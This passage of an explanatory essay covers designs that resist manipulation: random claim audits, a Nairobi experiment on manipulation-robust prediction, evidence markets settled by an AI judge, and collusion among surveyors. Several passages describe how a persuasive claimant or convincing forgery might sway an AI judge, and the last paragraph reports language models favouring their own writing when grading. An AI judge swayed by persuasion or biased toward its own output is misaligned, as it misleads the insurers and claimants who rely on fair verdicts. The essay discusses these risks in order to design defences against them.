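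Della Penna warns against fining people only because two verdicts disagree, since two careful inspectors may assess the same damage differently. A fine should require evidence of falsification, such as a supplier's confirmation that an invoice is fake.

The claimant must also be unable to influence the chance of an audit. Kota's proposal to have people review only the cases on which the models disagree or have low confidence does not meet this requirement. An insurer could still audit suspicious claims more often, provided that every claim, including those its model rates as certainly valid, faces at least the minimum audit rate. It could use a public source of random numbers to select claims for audit, so that neither claimants nor employees could influence the selection.

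### Measuring what it costs to fake each kind of evidence

An operator can also make lying less profitable by giving less weight to evidence that is easy to fake. Most trained decision rules give such evidence more weight if it was a good predictor before anyone had a reason to fake it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a case from Colombia in which local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a public programme. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

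Keeping the formula secret may only delay this. Some lenders in developing countries decide who gets a small loan by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recount a Bloomberg report about a swindler who worked out one lender's rule over several months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Retraining the rule after each round of manipulation may not help either. In one simulation, whose numbers the researchers chose to show how damaging manipulation can be, an operator who kept retraining was still alternating between two bad rules after a thousand rounds.

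Their alternative is to measure how much people change each behaviour when they gain from changing it, and to choose the rule that will be most accurate after people have adapted. They tested this on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Each participant installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the researchers paid cash.

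In the first part of the experiment, the app made random weekly offers tied to a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. People's responses showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. The researchers assumed that each additional change is harder for a person to make than the last. They estimated that one cent per text would produce about 29 extra texts a week, and one cent per outgoing call about two extra calls.

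The app then offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner, an intelligent person or some other type. The researchers randomly varied whether a standard rule or a manipulation-aware one set the payment. They also varied whether participants saw the formula and a calculator showing what they would earn. For income, the standard rule added money for outgoing calls and incoming texts and subtracted money for outgoing texts. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

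The measure of error was the typical gap between what a person received and what they would have received if the app had known their true characteristics.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule 23% less accurate. The manipulation-aware rule, when disclosed, was 9.3% less accurate than the secret standard rule. It therefore avoided about 59% of the accuracy loss from disclosure, though with a standard error of 19 percentage points, the true share could be much smaller or larger.

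Keeping the formula secret worked well here. When participants did not know it, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they knew it. But they were guessing for prizes of at most $10, so they had far less reason to persist than the swindler with the SIM cards.

The experiment is unusually good evidence because real people gamed a working rule for money, but it has limits. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence, so every version of the rule was a poor guide to what people deserved. For income alone, each disclosed rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations, too few to tell the two rules apart. The participants also acted individually, but if someone released an app that sent texts automatically, the measured costs could quickly become obsolete.

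An operator that cannot run such an experiment could ask people how hard each behaviour would be to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compare survey answers with measured costs in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. An outgoing call was about 1.4 times as costly to fake as a text in the survey, but about 14 times as costly in the experiment. Even so, their model predicts that an income rule based on the survey would achieve about four fifths of the accuracy improvement from using the measured costs. The order of the costs may therefore matter more than their exact size.

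The Kenyan rule was a short formula, and nobody in the experiment tried to persuade a language model, but the method could still help an insurer that uses an AI judge. The insurer could pay testers to forge letters, photographs and bank records, measure what each forgery costs, and then require at least one item that is expensive to fake before paying a large claim. Enforcing that requirement in ordinary software would be safer than instructing the model to apply it, since a persuasive claimant might talk the model out of it.

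### Paying for evidence directly

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying people for the evidence they contribute to a prediction market. Two of the four authors work at Gensyn. The paper is entirely theoretical, and its main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at a task. In that market, a piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly.

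Traders can submit a forecast, evidence or both. The market pays for forecasts by a logarithmic rule. If the previous forecast gave the eventual outcome a probability of *r* and yours gave it *q*, you receive

*β* ln(*q*/*r*),

where *β* sets the size of the payments. Let *β* be $100, and suppose you raise the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 80%. You gain $47 if "Yes" is right and lose $92 if it is wrong. If you really believe 80%, you expect to make about $19. Claiming 95% instead would reduce that to about $5, so you do best by reporting what you believe.

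The new feature is that *β* falls as good evidence accumulates. Suppose your evidence lowers *β* from $100 to $90 and you leave the forecast at 50%. You then receive $10 × ln 2, or $6.93, whichever side wins, so you can earn money without betting. If the market had already reached 95%, the same evidence would earn only about $2 on average, so the market pays most for evidence when traders are most uncertain. With two possible outcomes, the platform can't lose more than about $69.

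The market can also use the evidence itself to settle questions that no outside event can settle. Once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence, it calculates the share that supports each answer and draws the winner by a weighted lottery. The lottery limits what a trader can gain by hiding unfavourable evidence. At one setting, a trader who withholds 10 of 100 pieces can shift either side's chance of winning by at most five percentage points.

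This protection makes settlement much less accurate. At the same setting, an answer supported by 70% of the evidence, against 30% for its rival, wins only 60% of the time. Even an answer supported by all the evidence loses 27% of the time. A sharper lottery would let the 70% side win 98% of the time, but the limit on what the trader could shift would rise from five percentage points to 50. Hossain and colleagues reply that the market's creator can ignore the lottery's result and use the evidence the market collected. This is reasonable for comparing AI models, but if the evidence decided an insurance claim, the merchant would have an outside interest in what the market collected, and the proof does not cover that case.

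The proof covers only people who withhold genuine evidence. To keep out fabrications, Hossain and colleagues propose that an AI judge accept or reject each piece of evidence. Anyone could then offer a stake for the right to dispute the decision, and the highest bidder would write a counter-argument. The same judge would decide again after reading the whole exchange. A successful challenger would get the stake back plus a small reward, and an unsuccessful one would lose the stake. They decided against having other participants verify the evidence because those participants might hold bets.

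Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge "remains a centralized point of failure", though they expect better models to make fewer errors. They call making the system safe for real money "a substantial design and engineering problem". One weakness is that appeals return to the model that made the original mistake. Another is the auction, because someone who had planted false evidence could outbid honest challengers, write a deliberately weak objection and lose only the stake. Hossain and colleagues suggest limiting stakes to stop rich attackers from dominating disputes, but do not work out what the limits should be.

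One proposal for markets settled by an outside event is to measure the quality of evidence by how much it changes the AI judge's opinion. This conflicts with Della Penna's rule, because a contributor's own submission would then determine its price. A convincing forgery could earn more than a dull but genuine document. The forgery would do less damage than in a market settled by the submitted evidence, since it could not change the outcome, but the platform would still be paying contributors for how well they persuade the judge.

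### Collusion, false identities and biased evaluators

If an independent inspection is too expensive, an operator can compare advisers with one another. Suppose 11 surveyors inspect the same warehouse and each is right 80% of the time. If the insurer pays all of them $1,000 when the majority is right, one false report changes the payment only when the other ten split evenly, which happens 2.6% of the time. A surveyor who lies loses at most $26 on average. Della Penna proves that this loss shrinks exponentially as the group grows. If the insurer instead pays each surveyor for agreeing with the majority of the other ten, an honest report earns about $577 more on average than a false one.

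That margin exists only while the other surveyors are honest. If all 11 agree in advance to write "flooded", each is certain to receive $1,000, whereas honest surveyors average $788, so they would profit from colluding even if the merchant offered them nothing. Random inspections could break the agreement, but the insurer would need many of them. If there was a 50% chance of a flood beforehand and inspections are always right, a surveyor who saw a dry warehouse would gain by reporting honestly only if the insurer based more than 62.5% of payments on inspections. Della Penna says that removing each adviser's influence over their own pay does not stop a group from manipulating the result together.

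One person with several accounts can collude without anyone else's help. Someone who controls seven of the eleven accounts supplies six of the ten reports that decide what each of those seven earns. An evidence market has the same weakness, because its designers must set the lottery according to the largest share of evidence held by any one trader. A trader with 40 of the 100 pieces could spread them over eight accounts and look like eight small contributors. An insurer can check surveyors' licences, but an anonymous platform has no comparable way to count people.

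An independent evaluator can also be wrong. If the second inspector never looks behind the walls, a surveyor who correctly reports hidden damage loses the bonus. Della Penna's condition would not detect this error, because it measures *ε* against the inspector's verdict and counts agreement with it as honesty. Della Penna cites evidence that language models recognise and favour their own writing, so a surveyor might earn a better mark by drafting the report with the model that will judge it. Having a different model mark the report should reduce this advantage.
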